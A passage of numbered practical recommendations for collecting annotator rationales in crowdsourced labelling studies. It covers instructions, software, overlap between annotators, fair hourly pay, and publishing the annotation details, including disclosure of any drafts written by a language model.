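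2. Decide whether annotators should mark all the evidence or only enough to justify the label, and write the instructions accordingly. Include a rule for items with nothing to mark. In the web search study, workers typed a fixed phrase when the page's text could not support their judgment, which happened about 10% of the time. Keep the instructions short. McDonnell and colleagues found that detailed definitions and examples frustrated workers and that new borderline cases kept appearing. Some guidance on length was necessary, however, because without it people tended to copy too little.

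3. Give everyone the same software, and let them drag across phrases unless the evaluation needs separate words. Have annotators choose or confirm the label before they mark the evidence. Record how long each item takes, and save every person's original marks.

4. Assign several people to a shared subset and at least one to every other item. Limit how many items any one person can mark, so that the dataset doesn't mostly reflect one person's habits, but give each person enough items to become practised. Include a few items with obvious evidence to identify careless work.

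5. Set the pay from the times in the pilot, including the time to read the instructions. Hourly pay is better than a fixed price per item when the platform allows it. AY took three and a half times as long per review as AX, but also marked many more phrases. A fixed price would have given AY a much lower hourly wage for more thorough work. If a fixed price is unavoidable, check the hourly earnings after the first batch and raise the price or pay a bonus if they are too low. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), the journal version of the web search study, has a longer discussion of appropriate payment.

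6. Publish the exact instructions, pictures of the software, the pay and median time, and how the annotators qualified. Release each person's marks under an anonymous identifier alongside any merged mask, and explain the merging rule. If a language model drafted any rationales, name the model, include the unedited drafts, and identify which items people checked and which they marked from scratch.
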